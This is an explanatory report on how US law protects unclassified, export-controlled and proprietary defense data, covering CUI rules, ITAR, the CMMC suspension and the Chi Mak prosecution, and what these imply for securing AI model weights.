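# Unclassified export-controlled and proprietary data in defense industrial security, and what it implies for AI model weights

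## Classified, controlled and proprietary defense data: the legal categories

Private companies design and build most of the equipment that the US military uses, and their files hold the drawings, test results, software and manufacturing instructions behind it. Some of this information is classified, meaning that the US government has formally marked it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its disclosure would damage national security. A company that holds classified information comes under the National Industrial Security Program (NISP), which sets how contractors must protect it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), an arm of the Defense Department, clears and inspects such companies. (Since September 2025 the Defense Department has also gone by the name Department of War.)

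Everything else is unclassified, from cafeteria menus to the production drawings of many weapons. The claim being tested is that defense technology is most exposed here, because the strongest protections apply to classified information and much valuable technology is unclassified. Accounts of Chi Mak and Dongfan Chung, two contractor engineers convicted in federal court, seem to fit the claim, since much of what they took was reportedly unclassified. But "unclassified" covers several legal categories, each with a different party controlling access, and the claim is hard to assess without separating them.

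### Who applies each label, and what follows from it

Presidents set the rules for classification by executive order. The current order, Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009), requires four conditions to be met before information is classified for the first time. An official with "original classification authority" must make the decision. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had it produced. The information must fall within one of eight subject areas, including weapons systems and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The official must also reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage.

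Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and government officials to whom they delegate the authority can make the original decision to classify information. Contractors cannot. A contractor's engineer who thinks her work should be classified must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Contractor staff can mark documents Secret "derivatively", which means they copy or summarize information an official has already classified and apply the same marking. Some nuclear information is classified separately under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under the executive order on classification, only people the government has approved may have access to classified information, and those who fail to protect it can face criminal, civil and administrative sanctions.

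Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is a newer category. Agencies used to mark sensitive papers with their own labels, such as "for official use only" or "sensitive but unclassified". Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*, traces the present system to a 2010 executive order meant to end the confusion. The implementing regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), defines CUI as unclassified information that the government holds, or that others hold or create for it, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to safeguard. CUI has more than 100 categories, according to Mondaq's *Last Call* (2026), and the National Archives keeps the list.

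The definition excludes information in a company's own systems that did not come from an agency and that the company did not create or hold for one. Mississippi State University's guidance for researchers, *What is Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)?*, states more bluntly that proprietary information owned by a private company is not CUI. The regulation binds agencies directly, and contractors only through the agreements they sign. For a contractor, mishandling CUI is therefore mainly a contract problem, though an expensive one, because the Justice Department can use the False Claims Act against companies that bill the government without providing the security they promised. In November 2026 it announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace on this basis. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors*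 (2026) notes that the allegations did not identify any actual breach.

Formally, an "authorized holder" decides whether a document is CUI and must tell whoever receives it. But *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) describes contractors still unsure what they must protect and who must identify it, and an industry source told Starks that agencies do not always mark CUI clearly. A rule that the government proposed in June 2026, for contractors across all agencies, would have the agency list the CUI in each contract on a standard form. Contractors would still have to identify some CUI themselves, because the rule would require them to report any unmarked material they come across that looks like CUI within 72 hours and guard it until the agency decides.

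Export controls apply whether or not data is marked or covered by a contract. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which implement the Arms Export Control Act (State Department, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2022). The ITAR cover the weapons and components on a published list, and also "technical data", the information needed to design, make, operate or repair them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), technical data includes blueprints, drawings, photographs, plans and instructions, but not engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover a wide range of other goods, software and technology, much of it with civilian uses. Under both regimes, the company normally makes the initial decision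 about which controls apply to its items. In doubtful cases, the State Department can make a "commodity jurisdiction" determination, which settles which regime applies.

An export-controlled item needs a licence or an exemption before it goes abroad or to certain foreign persons. Data can be exported without crossing a border, because the EAR's definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under the same bureau's *Release*, letting a foreign person look at an item counts as a release if it reveals the technology. For example, a visiting foreign engineer who studies a controlled drawing on a screen in Ohio may have received an export.

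Proprietary data is information that a company owns and restricts for commercial reasons. The company assigns the label itself, and a "company proprietary" stamp mostly records how the owner wants the information treated. The information has stronger legal protection if it qualifies as a trade secret, which means that it has economic value because it is not public and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner can then sue someone who steals it, and federal prosecutors can bring charges. Unlike the holder of a Secret document, who must follow government rules for storing it, the owner of a trade secret chooses the security measures and risks losing legal protection if they are inadequate.

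These categories often overlap. Only classified information and CUI exclude each other by definition. Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding And Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) lists export-controlled technical data among the common examples of CUI. Classified information about a defense article counts as technical data under the ITAR, so a Secret drawing of a missile part is also export-controlled. Trade secrets that a company includes in a bid are proprietary, and the government agency may also have to treat them as CUI.

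### One drawing under different facts

Suppose a small manufacturer draws the metal cartridge case for a new small-caliber rifle round. The company has paid for the work itself, has no government customer, and keeps the file on a server that only a few employees can reach. The drawing is proprietary and very likely a trade secret. It is not CUI, because the company did not make it for an agency. It is not classified, and an official would struggle to classify it because the government neither owns nor controls it. Export law still applies. *The United States Munitions List*, the ITAR's list of weapons in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes caseless rounds and other unusual ammunition but has no general entry for an ordinary metal-cased rifle round, so the drawing would probably fall under the Commerce Department's export controls.

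Defense Department funding can turn a drawing into ITAR technical data even if the drawing itself doesn't change. The Munitions List has an entry for developmental ammunition that the department funds, along with parts specially designed for it. The entry excludes rounds already in production and rounds that the funding contract identifies as being for both civil and military use, and it applies only to funding dated January 23, 2021 or later. A drawing made under a contract covered by the entry will normally be CUI too, because the company created it for the government and export law restricts who may see it.

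Suppose instead that the company develops the round with its own money, and the Army later buys a batch and asks for a copy of the drawing. The government possesses that copy, so it is CUI if any law allows the Army to restrict it, which is likely for a trade secret or an export-controlled drawing. The status of the company's original is less clear. It did not come from an agency and was not made for one, so the definition of CUI appears to exclude it, even though it is identical to the Army's copy. The contract might provide otherwise, and a cautious company would protect both files the same way. Still, whether a file is CUI depends at least as much on where it came from and whom it was made for as on what it shows.

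If the company posts its self-funded drawing on the web, it loses the trade secret. The ITAR do not control information in the public domain, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (1993), and the EAR generally exclude technology that its owner has already published. The two regimes differ over how information may properly reach the public, as the University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* explains. Posting the Army-funded version would not end its status as CUI, because only the agency that designated it can release it, through its official process. Under Executive Order 13526, a leak does not automatically declassify classified information either.

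Finally, an official might classify the Army-funded drawing because it reveals how the round performs. The drawing would then stop being CUI and come under the NISP, but it would remain under the ITAR. The Munitions List also covers classified technical data about ammunition that the Commerce Department otherwise controls.

### Clearing people and clearing buildings

A security clearance is a judgment about a person, so an engineer with a Secret clearance may have only unclassified papers on his desk. Under the White House order, someone may see classified information only after an agency has found him eligible, he has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and he has a need to know the particular information. DCSA makes a similar judgment about a company and its premises, called a facility clearance, before the company may have access to classified material. Classification applies to information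 and may cover only part of a document. The order requires agencies to indicate which portions of a classified document are classified and which are not.

A cleared engineer in a cleared plant may work all week on unclassified drawings, and his clearance does not change their legal status. If he steals material, neither his clearance nor the plant's determines whether it was classified. A machine shop with no clearance may also lawfully hold drawings of real military value, as long as they are unclassified.

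### Why valuable data stays unclassified

Part of the explanation is that Executive Order 13526 itself discourages classification. Officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about whether to do so, and if they are in doubt about the level, they must choose the lower one. Basic scientific research stays unclassified unless it clearly relates to national security. Congress also discouraged over-classification with the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, which the Congressional Research Service discusses in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*.

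The supply chain is probably the more important reason. Weapons contain parts from small, specialized firms that need the drawings. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* covers a congressional hearing on November 18, 2026, at which Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, used heat treatment as an example. She said that firms like hers are often told to pass on only what a subcontractor needs, but that nobody can neatly cut up or redact an engineering drawing without removing critical manufacturing details. Some of these drawings end up printed out on the shop floor. Classifying them would mean getting security clearances for the heat treater and its staff, or finding another heat treater.

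Cost is another reason to leave drawings unclassified, and the best evidence comes from the cheaper rules for protecting unclassified data. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a company of five people, told the same hearing that he had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an outside assessment under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Defense Department program that checks whether contractors meet its security rules for unclassified data. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that the department suspended the program's next phase in July 2026 after government research suggested that it would push many businesses out of defense work, at an estimated cost to small businesses of over $7 billion. Lattie and Giddens had an interest in relief, though Lattie himself said that the threat was real and that the requirements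 should not be lowered. But if protecting unclassified drawings strains suppliers this much, classifying the same drawings would presumably strain them more. The department thus has reasons to leave a drawing unclassified that are unrelated to how much a foreign state wants it.

Aggregation can make unclassified data more sensitive. A rival learns little from one drawing of a cartridge case, but with the alloy, the heat-treatment schedule, the tolerances that failed in testing and the names of the suppliers, the rival may be able to skip years of trial and error. Executive Order 13526 allows an official to classify a compilation of unclassified items only if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the ordinary standards for classification and that the items do not reveal individually. A thousand drawings might save a foreign program a decade and still fail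 this test because they reveal no new relationship. An official also has to review the items as a collection, and a thief with access to a file server can assemble a collection that no official ever considered.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work, and anyone who copies them and has suitable hardware and software can run the model. Private companies make the most capable models largely with private money, so the weights start in roughly the same legal position as the self-funded drawing. They are proprietary, perhaps export-controlled, and neither CUI nor classified unless some tie to the government changes that. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers weights, if at all, in terms of property. The passage that Lawfare reproduces contains a promise to protect American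 ingenuity and intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it does not mention weights. Weights are also an extreme case of aggregation, because a single number is worthless but the complete file is the product, which a thief can copy without having to assemble it from parts.

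## What the rules require for classified and for unclassified data

An engineer at a company that makes missile parts might work on two drawings, one marked Secret and the other unclassified. The unclassified drawing is technical data under the ITAR, and it is also CUI because the company made it for the Defense Department. The engineer must handle the two drawings quite differently. Even fewer rules would apply to the unclassified one if the company had paid for it itself and had no government customer. The legal texts are good evidence of how much protection the government requires in each case, but not of how much the drawings actually get.

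### What a cleared company must do

The NISP's operating rule, 32 CFR Part 117, took effect in February 2021. Most of its duties come from a Defense Department manual from the 1990s, reissued in February 2006. To get a facility clearance under the rule, a company must name a senior manager who answers for its whole security program, a facility security officer who runs it, and an official responsible for detecting insider threats. All of them must be US citizens with clearances. If the company processes classified information on its own computers, it also needs a security manager for those systems.

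DCSA then looks at who owns and influences the company. The company fills in a form about its foreign shareholders (those holding 5 percent or more), directors, debts and revenue. If a foreign interest could use its influence to gain access to classified information or disrupt classified work, the company cannot have a clearance until it accepts restrictions. For a small foreign holding, a board resolution that excludes the shareholder from classified matters may be enough. A foreign parent company may have to give its voting rights to cleared US citizens under a proxy agreement and keep little besides the profits. The company must also report later changes in its ownership.

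Other duties continue for as long as the company holds the clearance. It must brief employees before they see classified information, retrain them every year, and tell DCSA about suspicious contacts and adverse information concerning cleared employees. It must also run an insider-threat program that brings together warning signs from different parts of the company, such as personnel and computer security. The government added the insider-threat requirement in 2016, long after the arrests of Chi Mak and Dongfan Chung.

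DCSA inspects cleared companies through security reviews and decides how often to hold them. Each company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify in writing that it did. A company that fails badly can lose its facility clearance, and with it the right to do classified work.

### Three drawings, step by step

An unclassified, export-controlled drawing made for the Defense Department is subject to both export law and a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The clause requires the contractor to follow SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for controlled unclassified information (CUI) on systems outside the government. A company that makes an export-controlled drawing privately has only export law and its own interests to consider.

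| Step | Secret drawing | Unclassified export-controlled drawing made for the Defense Department | Unclassified export-controlled drawing made privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see it | Cleared people who need to know and have signed a nondisclosure agreement | People whom export law allows and who have a lawful government purpose, after screening by the company | Anyone whom export law and the company allow |
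| Storage | Government-approved safe, vault or open storage area | Secure storage, with no particular lock or container specified | The company decides |
| Computers | Only systems that DCSA has authorized | Company systems that meet SP 800-171, and outside cloud services that meet a federal standard | The company decides |
| Copying | As little as possible, by authorized staff, with markings on each copy | Allowed for a lawful government purpose, with controls on removable media | The company decides |
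| Removal from the building | Approved mail, carrier or courier, with double wrapping and a receipt | The company tracks media in transit and encrypts digital copies or guards them physically | Free movement inside the United States, unless a foreign person gains access |
| Inspection | DCSA reviews and a yearly self-inspection | Mostly self-assessment, with some government assessments | No routine security inspection |
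| Reporting of loss | Prompt report to DCSA of any loss or suspected compromise, and to the FBI if espionage is possible | Report of a cyber incident within 72 hours | Usually voluntary, but compulsory for known transfers to China and some other countries |

Classified and unclassified data have different rules about who may see them. Before anyone sees the Secret drawing, the government investigates their background and decides whether to trust them. SP 800-171 requires contractors to screen people before giving them access to systems with CUI, but lets each contractor decide what the screening involves. Under export law, access depends mostly on citizenship and immigration status. The ITAR counts citizens, permanent residents and some refugees as "US persons", who can see unclassified technical data in the United States without a licence. A US citizen who secretly works for a foreign government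 therefore breaks no export rule by reading an unclassified drawing at his desk, but breaks the law when he sends it to that government.

A company with classified material must have a way to deter and detect its removal. The NISP rule calls for notices warning people that guards may inspect their belongings, but limits these inspections to areas where classified work takes place. Nothing similar applies to CUI, and SP 800-171 allows work at home if the company sets safeguards there. An unclassified drawing may benefit from the fences, guards and cleared staff that a plant has for its classified work, but a guard who finds the drawing in an engineer's briefcase may see no reason to stop the engineer.

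The NISP rule requires companies to number Top Secret items and inventory them every year. For Secret material, a company needs only a system that lets it find the material within a reasonable time. An engineer who made an extra photocopy of the Secret drawing could therefore also escape notice, unless someone searched his bag.

The rules for computers allow unclassified data to be more exposed to hackers. DCSA must authorize a system before it holds the Secret drawing, and such systems normally have no connection to the public internet. The CUI drawing can sit on an ordinary company network that is connected to the internet. A contractor may also use an outside cloud service whose security is equivalent to the Moderate level of FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud providers. According to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026), the Justice Department alleged that ILC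 Dover and ILC Astrospace had put CUI in a cloud service without making sure that it met this standard. The department also alleged that the companies lacked proper security plans for their own systems.

DFARS 252.204-7012 requires the contractor to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), the clause also requires the contractor to preserve images of the affected systems, let the department examine information and equipment, and pass the terms on to certain subcontractors. But the clause defines a cyber incident as something that happens through computer networks, so it probably does not require a report if the engineer photocopies the CUI drawing and takes it home. If he does the same with the Secret drawing, the company must start an inquiry as soon as it learns of it, and under the NISP rule it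 must presume that missing classified material is lost.

### How export law and trade secret law protect data

Export law sets serious penalties for sending technical data abroad without a licence, but has few rules on how to prevent it. Companies that make defense articles must register with the State Department and keep records of their exports. They must also prevent unlicensed access by foreign persons, and many write technology control plans to organize this. They can generally choose their own locks, passwords and network monitoring. A company that discovers a violation can usually decide whether to disclose it, though the State Department strongly encourages disclosure. But anyone who knows of an actual or proposed transfer of ITAR data to China must tell the department immediately.

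The ITAR come closest to prescribing a specific safeguard in a provision on encryption that took effect in March 2020. Under this provision, a company can send unclassified technical data abroad, or store it there, without this counting as an export, if it encrypts the data end to end to a specified strength and keeps it out of certain countries. The Commerce Department's export rules have contained a similar provision since 2016. Both are optional, so a company that keeps its data unencrypted on a server in Ohio does not violate export law by doing so, provided that no foreign person gets access without authorization.

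Trade secret law requires even less in advance. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 does not specify the "reasonable measures" an owner must take. A court considers whether the measures were reasonable after the theft, and may look at confidentiality agreements, access restrictions and how the company treated similar files. Its decision can therefore depend on what is normal for a company of that size. No government official inspects the measures beforehand to check whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service.

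### Rules for unclassified data since 2005

When the FBI arrested Chi Mak in October 2005, the NISP was already 12 years old and had detailed rules for safes, couriers and visitors. Export controls and the Economic Espionage Act were also in force. The Defense Department put distribution statements on technical documents specifying who could receive them, and companies that wanted certain export-controlled data from the department had to sign an agreement not to pass it on illegally. Individual contracts could add handling instructions. But no standard clause required all defense contractors with such data to secure their unclassified networks.

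The department's first steps were voluntary. In 2007 it began working with selected companies to protect sensitive information, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The executive order that created CUI followed in November 2010, but it was addressed to agencies, and the government-wide regulation took another six years.

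DFARS 252.204-7012 first appeared in November 2013. It initially covered unclassified technical information with military or space uses, and it already had the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. In 2015 the department broadened the clause and tied it to the new SP 800-171, whose requirements include logging what users do, controlling removable drives and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement them. The main rules that now protect unclassified drawings on defense contractors' computers came into force roughly a decade after Chi Mak's arrest, so his case is weak evidence of how well they work.

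NIST recommends stronger protection for some CUI than SP 800-171 provides. In February 2021, it published SP 800-172, which contains 35 enhanced requirements for CUI connected with critical programs or high-value assets. According to GAO, the enhanced requirements respond to "advanced persistent threats". These are skilled attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, with the resources to pursue a target over a long period. SP 800-171, the standard that most holders of CUI must meet, therefore lacks some of the measures that NIST recommends against the attackers who matter most here.

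### Three levels of certification

For years the department mostly took contractors' word that they were following SP 800-171. A 2019 report by its inspector general found that they were not following it consistently, and in 2020 the department created CMMC to check them. In 2021, after complaints about the program's complexity and cost, the department reduced its levels from five to three. The regulation establishing the revised program took effect on December 16, 2024 (Federal Register, 2025), and CMMC requirements began to appear in contracts on November 10, 2025.

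| Level | Information covered | Security requirements | Check under the original plan | Check during the suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nonpublic information provided or generated under a federal contract | 15 basic requirements | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | Outside assessment every three years if the CUI is defense-related, otherwise self-assessment | Self-assessment only |
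| 3 | CUI that needs extra protection | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Defense Department assessment every three years | Officials cannot require one |

Companies at every level must affirm each year that they meet the requirements. Program managers choose the level for a contract based on how sensitive its information is.

The department planned to introduce these checks in phases. In the first phase, contractors would assess themselves at Level 1 or Level 2. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026), outside certification at Level 2 was to start on November 10, 2026, Level 3 certification would follow in 2027, and all applicable contracts would include CMMC requirements in 2028.

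The department suspended the second phase on July 13, 2026, before it began, and ordered a 60-day review. Suppliers had complained about the cost and the long waits for an audit, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). A memorandum of September 3 made the pause binding on contracting officers. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the memorandum requires them to remove third-party assessment requirements from existing contracts as well as open solicitations.

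The review has not restored the requirement. More than 1,100 responses had arrived by September, and over half favored pausing and reforming CMMC. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the department's task force set out several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems. At the congressional hearing on November 18, witnesses were still discussing what the department might change during the pause. Lattie said the task force saw clearer marking of CUI as the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. MeriTalk reports that two witnesses also suggested secure online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive drawings without building systems to store them.

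In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. When it suspended the second phase, it cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a small company that needs outside certification and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. A self-assessment alone could hardly cost that much, so the higher figures presumably include the work of meeting the security requirements. Contractors handling CUI were supposed to have met those requirements by the end of 2017, so if the estimates are anywhere near right, many small companies probably still had a lot to do.

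### What the suspension changes

During the suspension, contractors still have to follow DFARS 252.204-7012 and SP 800-171, report incidents and assess themselves. The department also plans some government-led assessments. But National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026) explains that officials cannot require outside certification at Level 2 or a government assessment at Level 3 until the suspension ends. A contract might impose enhanced requirements in some other way, but the department cannot currently use CMMC to require certification against SP 800-172.

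For most contractors, the main check on the protection of CUI is their own assessment. Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) describes self-assessment as now the primary enforcement mechanism rather than an interim one, and warns that the risk of a False Claims Act case has, if anything, grown. That threat gives companies a reason to be careful and discourages dishonesty, but it depends on the government finding out about violations. In the ILC case, the government's settlement followed a whistleblower's lawsuit.

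There are reasonable doubts about how much certification would have added. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said in September that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment records only a company's position on a given day. She also complained that CMMC did not address making a manufacturing line resilient to attack, which matters because drawings end up in machine tools as well as office computers. Still, an outside assessor could at least check whether a company had a security plan and working login controls. DCSA's reviews of cleared companies also record only a given day, and nobody seems to think that makes them useless.

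The direction of reform is uncertain. The department asked industry about relying more on commercial security tools and contractors' own attestations, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026). If it makes that change, the rules for CUI will move further from the NISP's model of government inspection.

The rules for CUI are even less settled outside the Defense Department. The government-wide contract rule of June 2026 is still a proposal. Until a final version takes effect, civilian agencies have to rely on their own clauses and general federal requirements, and a company that works for several agencies may have different obligations for similar data.

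### RAND's comparison of the two regimes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organization RAND, looks for ways to secure advanced AI by studying existing security rules. It covers the NISP and the DFARS clause, along with rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, electricity, cloud services, health records and payment cards. It finds that security regimes depend on four things: leadership with enough authority and expertise, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. When any of these is weak, fewer firms comply and security gaps become more common.

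The NISP and the DFARS clause both impose many requirements on contractors, but they differ more in how compliance is verified. DCSA checks a company before it receives classified information, authorizes its computers and returns to inspect. Under the DFARS clause, a company can receive CUI largely on the basis of its own assessment. DCSA also oversees most of what a cleared defense contractor does with classified information, while contracting officers, the CMMC office, a separate Defense Department assessment center and the Justice Department share enforcement of the CUI rules. DCSA can withdraw a clearance directly, which threatens all of a company's classified business at once.

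These differences support the view that the law protects unclassified data less strongly, but they do not show how much theft either regime prevents. Mitch and colleagues caution that the regimes they studied reflect the politics of their time, and they draw both good and bad lessons from them without recommending that anyone copy them. The defense industry has roughly 200,000 companies, about three-quarters of them small businesses, and the NISP covers far fewer. Extending its inspections to every machine shop with a controlled drawing would be very different from inspecting the companies it covers now.

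### Privately funded data outside these rules

The largest gap is information that a company develops with its own money and does not hold for the government. This information is unclassified, so the NISP does not apply. It is not CUI either, so SP 800-171 applies only if the company has accepted it in a contract. Without such a contract, the company could keep its most valuable design on an unprotected laptop without breaking any of these rules.

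Privately funded data can still fall under the DFARS clause. The clause covers controlled technical information and other types of CUI that a contractor collects, develops, uses or stores in support of a contract. A self-funded drawing that a company uses to build parts for the Army may be covered, even if the company made the drawing before it had any military customer. Contractors have reason to argue over this, because including the drawing may bring the whole engineering network under SP 800-171. Data is most clearly excluded when the company does no government work with it.

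A company that privately holds export-controlled data must still keep it from unauthorized foreign persons. Two other measures cover foreign investment and ownership but don't set rules for storing data. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review some foreign investments in companies with critical technologies, including investments that give the foreign party no control. In section 847 of the fiscal 2020 defense authorization act, Congress also ordered foreign-ownership reviews for many Defense Department contracts worth more than $5 million, even where the work is unclassified.

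Another rule could require more companies to report intrusions. Under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure, covered companies will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. As of November 11, 2026, the final regulation was still under White House review, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), so the duty was not yet in force and it was unclear which companies it would cover. The rule would deal with reporting after an incident and would not establish a program like the NISP for a company's own designs.

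The same difficulty arises with private AI developers. In section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, Congress told the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys. But Mitch and colleagues point out that a security program based on federal purchasing would cover only developers that choose to sell to the government. It would also have limited power to impose strict requirements, because developers that found them too burdensome could decline the business.

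## Court records: what Chi Mak and Dongfan Chung took

Chi Mak and Dongfan Chung went on trial before Judge Cormac Carney in federal court in Santa Ana, California, Mak in 2007 and Chung in 2009. Prosecutors relied mainly on export law against Mak and on trade secret law against Chung, the two bodies of law that protect unclassified data even where no government contract does. The trials show what each law requires once data has left the company. Witnesses also described how the companies had guarded their papers, which the rules alone do not show.

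### The disc seized in 2005

Mak was a senior electrical engineer at Power Paragon, an Anaheim company that made power systems for Navy ships and submarines. On October 28, 2005, federal agents arrested his brother Tai and his sister-in-law at Los Angeles airport as they were about to fly to China, and found a CD in their luggage. According to the *Second Superseding Indictment* in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, Mak and his wife had copied documents onto three discs on about October 23, and Tai's son had then encrypted the contents and moved them to a single disc. The family allegedly wrapped that disc in women's clothing and packed it in a suitcase.

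The disc held some harmless files and three encrypted ones. One was a paper with slides on Quiet Electric Drive, a project to make Navy ships and submarines quieter. Noise is a submarine's greatest vulnerability, Judge Milan Smith wrote in *USA v. Chi Mak* (2012) for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Another was a paper on solid-state power switches, which protect a ship's equipment and switch it between power sources. The third was a slide presentation on the future of power electronics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once-hyped Chinese 'spy' case goes to the jury*. Prosecutors charged Mak with attempting to export the papers on the drive and the switches, but brought no separate charge over the presentation.

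The indictment also accused Mak of exporting, in March 2004, a proposal for the electrical system of the DD(X), a planned Navy destroyer. That count did not go to the jury. The Washington Times (2007) reported that prosecutors dropped it because they regarded Tai as the courier and planned to try him on it later.

Power Paragon had not marked the papers on the disc as classified or treated them as classified, according to The New York Sun's *Engineer Convicted of Spying for China*. This was awkward for the prosecution, which was presenting Mak as a spy. The New York Sun's *Prosecution* quotes the prosecutor, Gregory Staples, telling jurors on the first day that classifying such documents "would cost too much". Eugene Dotson, who founded Power Paragon, testified that a company that classified everything could not build anything. Both men had an interest in saying this, but their explanation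 matches what small suppliers told Congress in 2026 about the burden of protecting even unclassified drawings.

### How the government proved that the papers were technical data

To convict Mak under the Arms Export Control Act, the government had to prove that he willfully tried to export something on the Munitions List without a licence. He had no licence, so the two sides disputed whether the two papers contained technical data and whether Mak knew that sending them was illegal.

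At the government's request, the State Department certified both papers as technical data about eight to eleven months after the arrest. Under the Act, courts cannot review the department's decision that something is a defense article, and Mak's lawyers conceded this. Judge Carney therefore told the jurors to accept that both papers contained information required for designing, making, operating or testing defense articles, even if a witness had said otherwise.

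The definition of technical data also excludes anything in the public domain. Judge Carney instructed the jury that the government had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the papers' contents were not public. For each paper, he told jurors that it fell outside the definition if *all* the information in it was public, so one nonpublic passage was enough to keep a paper controlled. The jury also had to find that Mak had acted with the purpose of violating a legal duty he knew about, though he need not have read the regulations. The evidence on this point was strong, because Power Paragon had trained him extensively in export rules.

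### The public-domain defense

Mak's lawyers argued that he had copied conference papers. Mak had presented one of the two papers at a symposium in the United States in 2004, and his co-author Yuri Khersonsky, then a Power Paragon vice president, had presented it in Scotland the year before. Someone had given a talk on the switch paper a few months before the arrest. Defense witnesses testified that anyone could buy some of the material from the American Society of Naval Engineers' website, and that the government stopped the sales only months after the arrest. Two officials of L-3 Communications, Power Paragon's parent company, testified that the switch paper contained nothing sensitive and that its release to China would not threaten national security. The defense pointed out that none of the papers carried an export warning.

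Prosecutors replied that the talks had been unauthorized. Fred Witham, Power Paragon's head of security, testified that Mak had presented the papers without the company's approval, and that the company would have needed the State Department's permission first. The Los Angeles Times' *Accused spy's defense bolstered by e-mails* reports that the defense then produced messages from 2004 in which Mak told his supervisor and the company's president that he planned to attend a symposium. The messages suggest that management knew about the symposium, but they don't show that it cleared the paper for release.

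The government went further and argued that the public-domain exclusion did not apply to exports to China. In its brief, it noted that ITAR exemptions are unavailable for countries under an arms embargo, and it treated the exclusion as an exemption. Clif Burns, a Washington export lawyer, criticised this reading in the Export Law Blog's *Prosecution Run A-Mak* (2007). He wrote that an exemption lets someone export a controlled item without a licence, whereas public information falls outside the definition of technical data and so was never controlled. Under the government's theory, universities could face prosecution for teaching ordinary engineering to Chinese graduate students. Judge Carney's instructions were closer to Burns's view, because he told jurors without qualification that public information is not technical data.

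A harder issue is whether an engineer can make controlled data public by presenting it without permission. The ITAR's list of ways information becomes public included unlimited distribution at an open conference in the United States, with no mention of prior approval in that item. Matthew Lancaster, a reader of Burns's blog, objected that on this reading a company could hand out weapon blueprints at a trade show and export them freely the next day. Burns answered that the wording of the rules didn't support Lancaster's alternative, and that nothing suggested Mak had used the conferences as a ruse. Lancaster's reading makes better policy, but Burns's fits the text better, and defendants facing prison are usually entitled to have the rules applied as written.

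The jury convicted Mak on all five remaining counts in May 2007. Juries do not explain their verdicts, and the jurors may have decided only that something in each paper had never been made public. Prosecutors had stressed that the most relevant patent did not disclose the contents of the Quiet Electric Drive paper. They had also shown that Mak emailed a colleague a submarine-related question about the project four days before he tried to send the paper. Judge Carney sentenced him to 293 months in prison.

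### The Ninth Circuit's answers in 2012

On appeal, Mak argued that the jury instructions had relieved the government of proving that the papers were not public. Judge Smith disagreed, because the instructions treated that question as a separate part of the definition of technical data and left it to the jury. He did criticize the prosecutor for telling jurors in closing that the court itself had declared the Quiet Electric Drive paper to be technical data. He wrote that the statement, taken out of context, appeared objectionable and inaccurate, but he found that Mak had still been free to argue his case. Because he approved the instructions, he did not need to decide whether an unapproved conference talk can put controlled data in the public domain.

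Mak also claimed that the government had punished him retroactively, since nobody had certified the papers as technical data when he tried to send them. Judge Smith answered that the Munitions List works by category and could not name every document. The papers were already controlled because they related directly to warships, which were on the list, and the certification merely confirmed this. Smith also rejected a free speech challenge, reasoning that the law restricts data because of how it can be used, not because of any opinion it expresses. Mak had raised both objections for the first time on appeal, so he could win only by showing an obvious error.

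The ruling on retroactive punishment matters for unclassified data generally, because the law protects an export-controlled paper even if no official has reviewed it, it bears no label, and the engineer's own managers consider it harmless. A colleague who sees such a paper on the engineer's desk has little reason to worry.

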